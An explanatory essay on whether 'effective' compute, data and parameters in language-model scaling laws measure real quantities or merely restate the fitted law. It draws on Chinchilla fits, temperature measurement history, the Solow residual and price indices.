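# Effective compute, effective data and effective parameters: do they measure something real, or restate the scaling law?

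## What scaling laws predict and how inputs become "effective"

A neural scaling law is a formula that predicts a language model's performance from countable inputs such as parameters, training text and arithmetic operations. Researchers fit the formula to the results of many small training runs, then use it to forecast a large run before paying for it. Since about 2020, they have often replaced the raw counts with adjusted amounts called effective parameters, effective data and effective compute. For example, a passage already used in training might count as nine tenths of a new one, and a better training algorithm might count as doubling the computing power. These adjustments let researchers apply one formula to cases it wasn't designed for, but the adjusted inputs may just be whatever numbers make the formula fit.

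### Parameters, tokens, compute and loss

A language model is a neural network that takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network, and N is how many it has. D is the number of tokens that a training run processes. Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations in the run, and to a good approximation

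C ≈ 6ND.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, got the factor of six by counting arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition when the network makes a prediction. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many operations, so the total is about six.

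The law predicts the cross-entropy loss, L, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens of text. A lower loss is better. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a loss of 1.94 nats corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about one in seven.

Before anyone discounted low-precision parameters, researchers were already choosing which parameters to count to suit the curve. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings, the tables that turn each token and its position into a list of numbers, because the trend was much cleaner without them. The Chinchilla law, which later displaced theirs, counts every parameter. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) examines this difference.

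### The Chinchilla law

The later law comes from the AI laboratory DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, from 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the final losses with

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that an ideal predictor would still have, since nobody can fully predict the next word of a text. A/N^α is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited training data. These two terms make up the reducible loss, the part that more parameters or data can remove. The coefficients A and B set how large the terms are, and the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

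DeepMind first used the law to divide a compute budget between model size and training data. Its earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and about 300 billion training tokens, for which the formula gives a loss of about 1.99. A model with a quarter of the parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens needs similar compute, and the formula gives a loss of 1.94. The team trained that model and named it Chinchilla, which is now also the name of the law. It beat Gopher across a wide range of tests.

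Hoffmann and colleagues had a theoretical argument for splitting the loss into three terms, but the constants come from a flawed fit. The optimiser stopped too early, and rounding the original β from 0.2849 to 0.28 alone inflated the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published figure, fitted the same form again and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

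For Chinchilla, the two sets of constants give nearly the same total loss, 1.94 and 1.97. But under the published constants more data could reduce that loss by up to 0.16 nats, compared with 0.08 under the new ones. Effective units depend on the separate terms of the loss, so they also change with the choice of constants.

*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports another weakness in the form, which describes the original data well when fitted to all of it but forecasts less accurately as the gap in compute between the fitted runs and the predicted ones widens. The form is best treated as the historical baseline that later researchers keep and modify.

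### Where the raw counts stopped fitting

The scaling law assumes that every token is new, training starts from scratch, the model uses every parameter at full precision on every token, and the training method stays the same. Common training practices now violate all of these assumptions.

Chinchilla's training run already repeated some data, making 3.4 passes over its Wikipedia portion. The pressure to reuse text has grown since then because training compute is outpacing the supply of high-quality data (Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues, 2026, *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*). Four passes over 50 billion tokens and one pass over 200 billion both count as D = 200 billion, so the law predicts the same loss for both. This cannot hold when repetition is extreme. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) tested up to 1,500 passes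 over the same text, and no one expects a model to learn as much from the last pass as from the first.

Pretraining also makes it unclear what D should count. In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) took models pretrained on English text and trained them further on Python code. Counting only the Python leaves out the English, but counting both gives a page of English the same weight as a page of Python.

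Two networks with the same parameter count N can store each parameter in 16 bits or in 4. In *Scaling Laws for Precision*, Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024) trained 465 models at precisions from 3 to 16 bits to measure how lower precision affects performance. A routed network, or mixture of experts, has two parameter counts because it holds several versions of some of its layers and sends each token through only one or a few of them. The number of parameters stored can be many times the number used on any one token. In *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022) found that a scaling law based on either number alone could not describe these models.

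Algorithms improve as well. OpenAI calculated in 2020 that matching AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set the standard in 2012, took 44 times less training compute by 2019. Each operation therefore improved performance more in 2019 than in 2012, but C measures only the number of operations.

Some researchers wrote new laws for these cases, but the more popular fix is to keep the existing law and change its inputs.

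### Matched-loss inversion

Most effective units rest on one recipe, which Hernandez and colleagues applied to data in 2021. They asked how much Python a model of the same size, trained on Python alone, would have needed to reach the loss of their pretrained one. In general form:

1. Choose a reference model, meaning the standard algorithm, data and number format in whose terms the answer will stand.
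2. Train the reference model with varying amounts of the input in question and fit a curve of loss against that input.
3. Train the model of interest and observe its loss.
4. Solve the curve backwards for the amount of input at which the reference model would have reached that loss.

Step 4 gives the effective amount, and dividing it by the real amount gives the exchange rate. Clark and colleagues use nearly the same recipe for routed networks. They set the loss of a routed network equal to the loss of a dense one, which uses every parameter on every token, and solve for the dense network's size.

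Suppose the reference curve uses the published Chinchilla constants. For a hypothetical model with 1 billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, the parameter term is 0.354 and the data term is 0.536, so the predicted loss is 2.580. A team then trains a model of the same size on 20 billion tokens of more carefully filtered text and observes a loss of 2.486 on the same test text. If E and the parameter term are unchanged, the data term must have fallen to 0.442. Solving 410.7/D^0.28 = 0.442 gives D ≈ 40 billion. The 20 billion filtered tokens therefore reduce loss as much as 40 billion ordinary tokens would, so the effective data is twice the actual token count.

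It looks like a measurement, and in a sense it is one, but several things besides the observed loss went into the 2.

One is the choice of which input to credit. A loss of 2.486 is also what the reference model would reach with about 2.5 billion parameters and the original 20 billion tokens, or with 2.1 times the compute if parameters and tokens grow in step. The team credits the data because it knows it changed the data, but the loss alone doesn't identify which input changed. Effective compute also requires a rule for how N and D grow together, because without one the reference model has no single curve of loss against C. The usual rule is to choose the split that minimises loss for a given C. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives the resulting ratio of tokens to parameters, which varies as C^((α−β)/(α+β)) and so is nearly constant when α and β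 are close.

The estimate depends just as much on the constants. With the values from Besiroglu and colleagues, the observed loss of 2.486 in the same example corresponds to about 29 billion tokens instead of 40 billion, an exchange rate of 1.4. Small errors in the loss also produce proportionally larger errors in the effective data. An error of 0.01 nats shifts the effective data by roughly 0.01/(β × data term), which is 8% in the example and 22% for a model as well trained as Chinchilla, where the loss curve has flattened.

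Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, met this problem when studying repeated text and avoided the formula. They trained reference models on several amounts of fresh text and interpolated along the measured curve to find the equivalent amount. The values from the measured curves rose with the number of tokens per parameter, while those from inverting a fitted law showed no consistent trend. Matched-loss inversion therefore needs a reference curve, but the curve does not have to come from a scaling law.

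The recipe also works only within a limited range of losses. Under the published constants, a reference model with 1 billion parameters cannot reach a loss below 2.044, however much text it trains on. If another model of that size had a lower loss, its effective data could be called either undefined or infinite.

Many researchers replace D or N in the Chinchilla form with a short formula for the effective amount and fit the formula's free constants to all their runs at once, instead of inverting the scaling law for each run. Muennighoff and colleagues do this for repeated text, and Kumar and colleagues do it for precision. Fitting all the runs together gives steadier numbers, but it assumes that a discount is the right kind of correction and fixes the discount's functional form in advance.

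### More data, or a better coefficient

Return to the filtered text that was worth twice its real amount. If the effective data is m times the real data, the data term becomes

B/(mD)^β = (B × m^−β)/D^β.

For m = 2 and β = 0.28, the factor m^−β is about 0.82, so doubling the effective data is equivalent to lowering B by about 18%, from 410.7 to roughly 338. (With the β of Besiroglu and colleagues, the reduction would be 22%.) Both descriptions give the same loss for every N and D, so no measurement of loss can favour one over the other. "The filter doubled our data" therefore describes the same fact as "the filter lowered B", although the first sounds like a finding about text and the second like bookkeeping.

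Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, write both versions into a single equation. One side replaces the real parameters and data with effective ones, which grow exponentially with the calendar year. The other side uses the real inputs, and the terms of the law shrink each year instead. The coefficient is no more fundamental than the effective inputs. Kaplan and colleagues had already warned that the corresponding constants in their own law depend on the vocabulary and on how the text is tokenized, and so have no "fundamental meaning".

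The claim that the filter doubles the effective data at every scale is still empirical, because the multiplier m is constant only if the improvement leaves β unchanged. Suppose better text raised β from 0.28 to 0.30 and left B unchanged. The effective data would then be 5.4 times the real data at 20 billion tokens and 7.6 times at 2 trillion, so no single multiplier would describe the filter's effect.

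Experiments can check this. Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, varied the architecture and the noise in the training data of machine-translation models and found that the data exponent hardly changed, so more data could make up for a slightly worse architecture. The exponent did get significantly worse when they replaced human translations with machine-made ones. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, go further and argue that generic features of current language models fix the exponents, so data and architecture affect only the coefficients. If they are right, stable exchange rates should be common. The historical record is less decisive. When Ho and colleagues let the exponents vary in their fits to a decade of published models, those fits predicted held-out data about as well as their preferred version with fixed exponents.

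### Four families of effective unit

- Effective data under repetition counts each reused token as some fraction of a fresh one.
- Effective data from pretraining credits a pretrained model with the additional text on the target subject that a model trained from scratch would have needed.
- Effective parameters restate a low-precision or partly active network as the size of an ordinary network with the same loss.
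- Effective compute restates better algorithms as extra operations, so that if each year's methods need half the compute of the last year's for the same performance, effective compute doubles every 12 months, in the definition that *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) uses.

The recipe gives a number for any loss the reference model can reach. For all four families, it is still unclear whether that number measures a property of the text, the network or the algorithm, which a different experiment would reproduce, or is only the result of inverting the scaling law.

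## Three views of what an effective unit is

People who use effective units treat them in three ways. On the realist view, an effective unit estimates a quantity that exists whether or not anyone fits a scaling law, much as a thermometer estimates temperature. On the definitional view, an effective unit is the fitted law solved for one of its inputs, and it adds no fact to that law. On the index view, an effective unit is a conventional summary, like a consumer price index, and is judged by whether it serves its purpose within a stated range. These labels classify published work, but hardly any of the researchers below use them. Most never ask whether effective units measure something real, and some papers fit two of the labels.

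### The realist view

Realists about measurement think that measuring something means estimating a property that doesn't depend on the measurer's beliefs or methods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives the usual arguments for this position. Scientists talk about measurement error and try to reduce it, which makes little sense unless there is a true value that a measurement can differ from. Different procedures also tend to give similar results, and the obvious explanation is that they measure the same property.

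On this view, a language model has a certain usable capacity, a text contains a certain amount of learnable material, and the counts N and D are rough proxies for these two quantities. The loss depends on the quantities themselves, which can change while the counts stay the same, as when parameters are stored in fewer bits or a text is repeated.

The main evidence is that one correction often fits many runs. Muennighoff and colleagues fit many runs with one short formula for repetition, and Kumar and colleagues do the same for precision. If the discount on a repeated token were only a name for the gap between a run and the scaling law, each run would need its own discount. A formula with a few constants could easily have failed to fit such data. The fit is therefore some evidence of a regularity in how networks learn, though weaker evidence if the researchers tried several formulas and kept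 the best.

There are also theories in which an effective quantity comes first and the scaling law follows from it. Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Frontiers*, treat learning as the collection of separate patterns, ranked from the most common to the rarest. The frequency of the pattern at rank k falls as k^−a, with a greater than 1. A model learns common patterns before rare ones, so there is a rank k\*, the effective frontier, that separates what it has learned from what it hasn't. The reducible loss is the total frequency of the patterns beyond the frontier, which gives

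L − E ∝ k\*^−(a−1).

More resources push the frontier outwards. If only parameters are scarce, it reaches a rank proportional to N^γ, where γ is at most 1 and reflects how efficiently the architecture uses its parameters. If only data is scarce, it reaches a rank proportional to D^(1/a), because rarer patterns take more data to appear. When several resources are scarce, the tightest limit approximately sets the loss, whereas the Chinchilla law adds the parameter and data terms.

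This theory supplies a mechanism for an exchange rate. Zou and colleagues show that if a learner has to see a pattern m times before learning it, the frontier depends on D/m and the exponent stays the same. A learner that needs two sightings per pattern would therefore get about as far with half the data as one that needs four would with all of it, at every scale. "Twice the effective data" would then describe a property of the learner, which someone could in principle measure by counting the sightings it needs, without fitting a loss curve.

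But the theory assumes these patterns, and adjusting γ can hide a good deal of mismatch between the predicted and fitted exponents. If the published Chinchilla data exponent of 0.28 equals (a−1)/a, then a is about 1.39 and the parameter exponent should be 0.39γ. The fitted value is 0.34, which matches if γ is 0.87. A different γ would have matched any other parameter exponent up to 0.39 equally well.

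Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, bound a network's error in terms of N_e, the number of parameters it actually uses to divide the input space into small cells. More cells allow a finer approximation. If the inputs vary in d dimensions and s measures the smoothness of the function to be learned, the error is at most proportional to N_e^(−γs/d), where γ now measures how much the network reuses parameters across cells. Here too the effective amount is a count of something in the network. But N_e affects the bound only through the number of cells, so a network that made as many cells with fewer effective parameters would have the same bound.

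Most realist usage involves less theory. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, takes effective compute as its core input. Better algorithms make each operation "more potent", and one adjusted total covers both hardware and algorithms. This assumes that doubling effective compute has the same consequences whether the doubling comes from hardware or algorithms.

Agreement between methods would support that assumption, and there is limited evidence of it. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) used time horizons from the evaluation organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. They divided the growth rate of the horizon by its sensitivity to compute, subtracted the growth rate of compute, and attributed the remainder, about 3.5× a year, to algorithms.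 Ho and colleagues had estimated nearly 3× a year from losses on text, a rather different measure. But the 95% interval on the newer estimate runs from about 2× to 37×, so it would have agreed with almost any earlier estimate.

### How thermometers got out of the circle

The obvious objection to realism is circularity, since converting loss to effective data relies on the law that the effective data should help to test. Temperature had the same problem. Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science, tells the story in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), and NYU's lecture notes on the book lay out the problem in steps. Someone wants to measure a quantity X but can observe only Y, such as the height of liquid in a tube. They need a law, X = f(Y), to get X from Y, but they can't test that law by experiment without already having values of X. For effective data, X is the equivalent number of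 tokens, Y is the loss, and f is the inverse of the reference curve.

This was a practical problem because thermometers filled with different liquids gave different readings. If mercury, alcohol and water thermometers are set to match at the freezing and boiling points of water, then when the mercury one reads 50 degrees, the alcohol one reads 44 and the water one reads 26.

Jean-André De Luc tried to settle the matter in 1772 by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating the temperature each mixture should reach. On his scale, which put boiling at 80 degrees, one mixture should have reached 40.0. The mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol thermometer 33.7 and the water thermometer 19.2, so De Luc chose mercury. His calculation assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at any temperature. John Dalton rejected that assumption and argued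 that the true temperatures of the mixtures were higher than De Luc had calculated, while René-Just Haüy's theory implied that they were lower.

In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault made progress by requiring only that thermometers of the same type agree with each other, whatever temperature is. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer of ordinary glass read 354.0 and one of crystal read 360.5. Air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340 degrees, and Regnault adopted air as the standard. His apparatus used mercury thermometers for a minor correction, which was acceptable because the correction was small and the test was whether the final readings agreed, however he had obtained them.

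Tal (2013) argues in *Old and New Problems in Philosophy of Measurement* that experiments like Regnault's greatly narrowed the choice of a standard thermometer fluid. In Tal's view, the physicist Ernst Mach ignored this when he claimed that there is no fact about which fluid expands evenly until people choose a standard. People started from the bodily feeling of hot and cold, then refined the concept of temperature and the instruments over many rounds, using each to correct the other. Each round made the next theory easier to test. Chang calls this process epistemic iteration.

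Chang is not a realist, which makes the precedent slightly awkward for realists. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, quotes him as saying that scientific progress "cannot mean closer approach to the truth". Isaac defends realism on the narrower ground that methods with different assumptions sometimes converge on one value. His example is Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a mole of a substance. Jean Perrin obtained it from the jittering of small particles in a fluid. Robert Millikan measured the charge of an electron with falling oil drops, then divided the known charge of a mole of electrons by that value. Millikan treated the jittering that Perrin relied on as noise. Other methods used the radiation of hot bodies and the blue of the sky. Isaac concludes that the number is a stable feature of the world, even if some of the theory around it is wrong.

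By that standard, effective units are still near the stage of De Luc. Two teams that invert the same Chinchilla curve share its errors, as two mercury thermometers made of the same glass would, so their agreement proves little. The few comparisons between different instruments have not all shown agreement. Chai and Xiong's measured curves and their fitted law differed on how the value of a repeated token changes. Regnault's kind of test can also fail to single out one type of instrument, because several types may each be self-consistent and still disagree with one another, or every type may fail.

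### The definitional view

The case for the definitional view starts from the fact that if loss falls steadily as data grows, each loss within the curve's range corresponds to exactly one amount of data. Any run with a loss in that range therefore has an equivalent amount of data, whatever caused the loss. Putting that amount back into the curve returns the observed loss exactly, so no observation could show that the conversion was wrong.

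If a software bug during training raised the earlier reference model's loss on 20 billion tokens from the predicted 2.580 to 2.70, inverting the scaling law would give an effective data size of 9.7 billion tokens. By this measure the bug destroyed about half the data, even though the model trained on all 20 billion tokens. The figure correctly expresses how bad the loss is in units of tokens, but it doesn't show what went wrong.

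The same complaint applies to effective compute. Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, explains the standard definition in the institute's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* (2026). The compute efficiency gain is the compute the old method would have needed to match the new model's performance, divided by the compute the new method used. Effective compute is that gain multiplied by the compute used. The compute used cancels, leaving only the compute the old method would have needed. So saying that a model is good because it had a lot of effective compute amounts to saying that it is good because the old method would have needed a lot of compute to produce a model as good.

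Someone with the definitional view can accept the realist's point that one correction fits many runs and still deny that "effective tokens" names a real quantity. A change in the coefficient B would describe the same losses, so a successful formula for repeated text is a discovery about how loss depends on repetition. Calling part of the formula "effective tokens" doesn't add to that discovery.

Besides their theory of effective parameters, Zhao and Ren solve the loss curve for the resource needed to reach a target loss. They derive that halving the excess loss multiplies the resource by 2^(1/exponent), which is about 12 times the data for an exponent of 0.28. Without the name "effective data", this inversion looks modest: the result is plainly a data requirement, and nobody would ask whether it exists apart from the curve.

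### The Solow residual and the accounting identity

Economists have argued about a quantity of this kind since the 1950s. In *Technical Change and the Aggregate Production Function* (1957), Robert Solow wanted to know how much of American growth came from more machinery and how much from better methods. He assumed that output Q depends on capital K and labour L through

Q = A × F(K, L),

where A stands for technology. Nobody can observe A, so Solow found its growth by subtraction:

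growth of A = growth of Q − s_K × growth of K − s_L × growth of L.

The weights s_K and s_L are the shares of income that go to capital owners and to workers. In a competitive economy with constant returns to scale, each share also equals the percentage by which output rises when that input rises by 1%. Suppose output grows by 3%, capital by 4% and labour by 1%, and capital receives a third of all income. The inputs then account for two percentage points of the growth in output, so A must have grown by 1%.

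Solow found that output per hour of work in the United States roughly doubled between 1909 and 1949, and he attributed about seven eighths of the increase to A. Economists now call this remainder the Solow residual. Moses Abramovitz had found a similar remainder a year earlier and called it a "measure of our ignorance" about the causes of growth. The residual includes everything that raises output other than the inputs economists measured, along with any errors in measuring those inputs.

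Some AI researchers use this framework explicitly. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) treats computing power as the capital of AI and algorithmic efficiency as "capital-augmenting" progress, which has the same effect as multiplying the capital. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) carries out the subtraction for consulting, data analysis and management tasks. Newer models cut the time per task by 0.083 a year on a logarithmic scale, or about 8%. Growth in training compute accounts for 0.048, and the remaining 0.035 counts as algorithmic progress, "effectively the Solow residual of AI production". That remainder also includes gains from people learning to use the models, which aren't algorithmic progress, so Abramovitz's phrase fits it well.

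The harshest critics of the economic version argue that it can't fail an empirical test. In *Laws of Production and Laws of Algebra* (1974), Anwar Shaikh invented an economy whose data points, plotted as output per worker against capital per worker, spelled the word HUMBUG. Solow's procedure fitted a standard production function to those points almost perfectly.

The explanation is bookkeeping. The value of output is by definition the sum of wages and profits, V = wL + rK, where w is the wage and r is the rate of profit on capital. If the workers' share of income, s, stays constant over time, this equation can be rewritten as

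V = constant × w^s × r^(1−s) × L^s × K^(1−s).

That is the Cobb–Douglas production function, the most common form in economics, with w^s × r^(1−s) in place of A. It holds in any economy with constant income shares, whatever its technology, so a good fit is not evidence about the technology. Jesus Felipe and John McCombie developed this argument and collected it in *The Aggregate Production Function and the Measurement of Technical Change: "Not Even Wrong"* (2013). In some of their simulations, they gave firms a known technology and added up the firms' output in money terms. Regressions on the totals recovered the income shares rather than that technology.

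Solow answered in 1974 that his subtraction assumed a production function in order to calculate A, and had never tested it. A real test has to restrict A, for example by making it grow at a steady rate. When Solow did this with the HUMBUG data, the fit collapsed. Shaikh later responded that a more flexible path for A restores the fit.

Other economists tried to shrink the residual by measuring inputs better. Dale Jorgenson and Zvi Griliches (1967) adjusted capital and labour for quality and at first had almost no residual left, a result they later softened under criticism. Chang-Tai Hsieh (2002), in *What Explains the Industrial Revolution in East Asia?*, used the fact that output equals wages plus profits to calculate the growth of A from the growth of wages and of returns to capital. The result can differ from the usual calculation if the data on wages and returns come from independent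 sources. The two roughly matched for South Korea and Hong Kong, but for Singapore Hsieh's estimate was more than two percentage points a year higher, which pointed to a problem in the national accounts.

Most of this also applies to effective units. Like Solow's subtraction, inverting each run's loss separately allows one free number per observation, so no set of losses can contradict it. The joint fits for repetition and precision tie these numbers to a short formula, so they can fail, as the steady trend did on HUMBUG. Shaikh's response applies too, because a discount formula with enough adjustable constants will fit almost anything.

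The charge is much weaker against the scaling law itself. A model's loss is measured in a separate test on text, not calculated from its parameters and tokens, so real runs can miss the Chinchilla curve. The law becomes an identity only when someone converts the inputs into whatever amounts put the runs back on the curve. As Hsieh's method suggests, the remedy is to obtain the effective amount from a second source that doesn't use the same loss.

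### The index view

In 1966, Solow described the production function as either a parable or a device for handling data, worth keeping as long as it gives good empirical results. This is close to the index view of effective units.

A price index illustrates this. Suppose a household buys 100 loaves at $1 each and one computer at $100 in the first year, then 100 loaves at $1 each and ten computers at $10 each in the second. The first year's basket cost $200 in the first year and $110 in the second, a fall of 45%. The second year's basket would have cost $1,100 in the first year and cost $200 in the second, a fall of 82%. Both calculations are correct, and there is no further fact about how far prices in general fell, because the answer depends on how much weight computers get.

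The effect can be large in real statistics. Karl Whelan, in *A Guide to the Use of Chain Aggregated NIPA Data* (2000), calculated that the US economy grew by 4.5% in 1998 at the prices of 1995, and by 37.4% at the prices of 1970, when computing power was far more expensive. Statisticians kept using GDP, but responded to the problem by updating the weights every year and linking the yearly growth rates into a chain.

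For effective units, the reference model takes the place of the base year. In the earlier example, where better text raised the data exponent from 0.28 to 0.30, 20 billion of the better tokens were worth 5.4 times as many ordinary ones. But matching a run on 20 billion ordinary tokens takes 4.1 billion of the better ones, a multiplier of 4.9. Both multipliers describe the same improvement, but they are equal only when the two exponents are equal.

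Researchers who work in this spirit say what they are holding fixed. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) place models on a common scale of capability and report progress both as the fall in compute needed for a fixed capability and as the rise in capability for a fixed compute budget. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) find that measured progress depends strongly on the reference algorithm and on the amount of compute. This is a problem for the realist view, but people who compile price indices routinely deal with the same kind of dependence.

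An index can be useful for many purposes even when it is vague. Ho's post for Epoch AI collects estimates for pretraining that range from about 1.1× to 300× a year. Ho's own best guess, which also covers the later stages of training, is 10×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. He doesn't trust any particular figure, but thinks the evidence is good enough to say that the compute needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year.

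An index can mislead people who use it in conditions where its weights no longer apply. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use effective compute in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* and explain how it could mislead them. They ask whether AI systems that improve AI research could set off an acceleration that sustains itself without more human researchers or computing power. They define algorithmic efficiency, A, as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. One simple measure of A, based on the training compute needed to match the loss of OpenAI's GPT-2, rose 700-fold between 2019, when that model was released, and 2026.

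In their model, acceleration sustains itself if the product of three sensitivities exceeds 1. The first is the return on research, the growth of A relative to the growth of research effort, which they put at about 1. The second is the response of capability to A, which they put at 6.5. The third, the response of research effort to capability, must therefore exceed about 0.15. This means one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate 9% for recent models, which is below the threshold.

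The figure of 6.5 comes from data on compute. Cunningham and colleagues apply it to algorithms by assuming that A and training compute, T, affect capability only through effective compute, their product A × T. They are careful about the parts that are convention. For instance, the 6.5 depends on how they scale the capability index, but the product that determines the result does not.

Their appendix takes up the assumption itself. Researchers can seldom observe algorithmic progress, it explains, so they estimate it as the gain in capability that compute doesn't explain, just as economists estimate productivity with the Solow residual. They suppose that

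capability = A × T

and calculate A as capability divided by T. Cunningham and colleagues call this model misspecified, on the ground that algorithmic progress so far has mostly favoured large training runs. As an extreme alternative they offer

capability = min(A, T) × T,

in which better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to exploit them.

In such a world, if A is 100 and T is 10, capability is 100. The residual, which is capability divided by T, is then 10. This is just the amount of compute and has nothing to do with the algorithms. If T doubles to 20 and the algorithms stay the same, capability rises to 400 and the residual to 20. An analyst would report that algorithms had become twice as efficient, although nobody had improved them. If T then stays at 20, no improvement in algorithms will raise capability above 400.

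The residual would have been a good summary while compute was growing. It would fail for a lab that improves its algorithms on fixed hardware, which is the case that matters most for self-improvement. The appendix leaves open the possibility of acceleration. Researchers may have found algorithms that favour large runs because they expected large runs, and with a fixed supply of compute they might look for other kinds. The exchange rate between algorithms and compute would then depend partly on what researchers had reason to look for, which is hard to reconcile with its being a fixed property of the algorithms already in use.

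### Questions that would separate the views

Someone who holds one of these views should expect different answers from the others to at least some of the following questions.

- Does an exchange rate estimated on some runs predict the loss of runs that played no part in the estimate? A realist expects it to work well beyond the original range, and on the index view it should work nearby. The definitional view gives no reason to expect more than the fitted formula would predict without any talk of effective amounts.
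- Can anyone determine the effective amount before seeing the loss, for example by counting patterns in a text or measuring how much a network can store? A success here would do the most damage to the definitional view.
- Do different instruments agree? A team could match the same models against several families of reference model, or on several test texts, and compare the exchange rates.
- Does the multiplier stay the same as compute grows? Scale-dependent algorithms would rule out a single multiplier, though an index that states its scale could survive them.
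- Do corrections combine? If repetition halves the value of some data and low precision halves the value of some parameters, a realist expects both discounts to hold when a team uses the two together. Nothing in the definition of either discount guarantees it.
- Does a model with 40 billion effective tokens resemble one trained on 40 billion real tokens in anything besides the loss that someone used to match them? If it does, the effective amount has predicted something that didn't go into its calculation.

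## What an effective unit must predict to be more than a definition

An inverted loss curve fits its own run by construction, so evidence for an effective unit has to come from runs or measurements that the inversion didn't use. Several tests can provide it, but passing some of them is much stronger evidence than passing others. The worked examples below use the published Chinchilla constants and invented observations, except where a source is cited.

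### Attainability

An effective amount exists only if the reference model could reach the observed loss. Suppose a team has trained the reference model, again with 1 billion parameters, on amounts of fresh text from 1 billion to 200 billion tokens. By the Chinchilla formula, its losses run from 3.28 down to 2.33. A loss of 2.486 lies inside that range, so the team can read the equivalent, 40 billion tokens, off the curve. For a loss of 2.10, the formula gives about 64 trillion tokens, but that is over 300 times the largest amount the team tried. A loss of 2.00 is below the floor of 2.044 for a model of this size, so no amount of text could produce it.

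Psychologists found the same limit when measuring loudness. Narens and Luce (1986) explain in *Measurement* that a listener can't always match a given tone by adjusting the frequency of another tone of fixed intensity, because human hearing has a limited range. The workable requirement is "restricted solvability", which means that if one setting is too loud and another too quiet, some setting in between must match. Loss curves generally meet this requirement, which is why interpolating between measured runs is safer than extending a formula past them.

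A discount formula sets narrower limits. Suppose a model with 1 billion parameters makes eight passes over 20 billion tokens, for a total of 160 billion. If each repeated token is worth between zero and one fresh token, the loss must fall between 2.343, the value for 160 billion fresh tokens, and 2.580, the value for 20 billion. A loss of 2.65 would still correspond to a point on the curve, at 12.9 billion fresh tokens, but that is fewer than the 20 billion distinct tokens the model trained on, so the repeated tokens would have negative value. Chai and Xiong found losses above the corresponding upper limit in about a quarter of the repeated runs they could check.

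Passing this test proves little, since a run spoiled by a software bug usually passes too. Failing it is more informative, but the implications depend on the kind of failure. If the loss is below the reference model's floor, a realist can reply that a thermometer with frozen mercury doesn't show that there is no temperature, and can look for a larger reference model. That reply doesn't help when the loss is above the ceiling of a discount formula, because the reference model can easily reach such losses. The problem in that case is the formula's assumption that repetition only ever supplies less data. On the index view, either failure just marks the edge of the range in which the unit is usable. On the definitional view, it means only that an equation has no solution.

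### Small errors in loss, large errors in tokens

Even where an equivalent exists, solving the scaling law for it may give only an imprecise value. An error of 0.01 nats in the loss shifts the effective data by a fraction of about 0.01/(β × data term), which grows with the amount of training data because the data term shrinks. At Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens, the shift is about 22%. The exact range is lopsided, from 1.13 trillion tokens if the loss is 0.01 too high to 1.75 trillion if it is 0.01 too low. The constants from Besiroglu and colleagues make the curve even flatter, which widens the range.

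| Training tokens | Shift from a 0.01 error, published constants | Same, constants of Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 7% | 8% |
| 200 billion | 13% | 18% |
| 1.4 trillion | 22% | 36% |
| 15 trillion | 43% | 87% |

Effective compute has the same weakness. With parameters and data in the best proportion, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* inverts the published law to

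C = 5.4 × 10^19 / (L − 1.69)^6.5.

The power of 6.5 turns a 1% error in the reducible loss into an error of about 6.5% in compute. Chinchilla's reducible loss is about 0.25, so an error of 0.01 in the loss is 4% of that and changes the effective compute by about 26%.

The value of a single repeated token is even harder to estimate, because researchers must first subtract the fresh tokens, which leaves all of the error in the remainder. Chai and Xiong trained a model with 59 million parameters for two passes over the same 25 billion tokens and estimated that a repeated token was worth 0.85 of a fresh one. They measure loss in bits per byte of text and treat differences below 0.002 as unresolved. Shifting the loss by 0.002 in either direction gives values from 0.63 to 1.12, and a value above 1 would mean that a repeated token is worth more than a fresh one.

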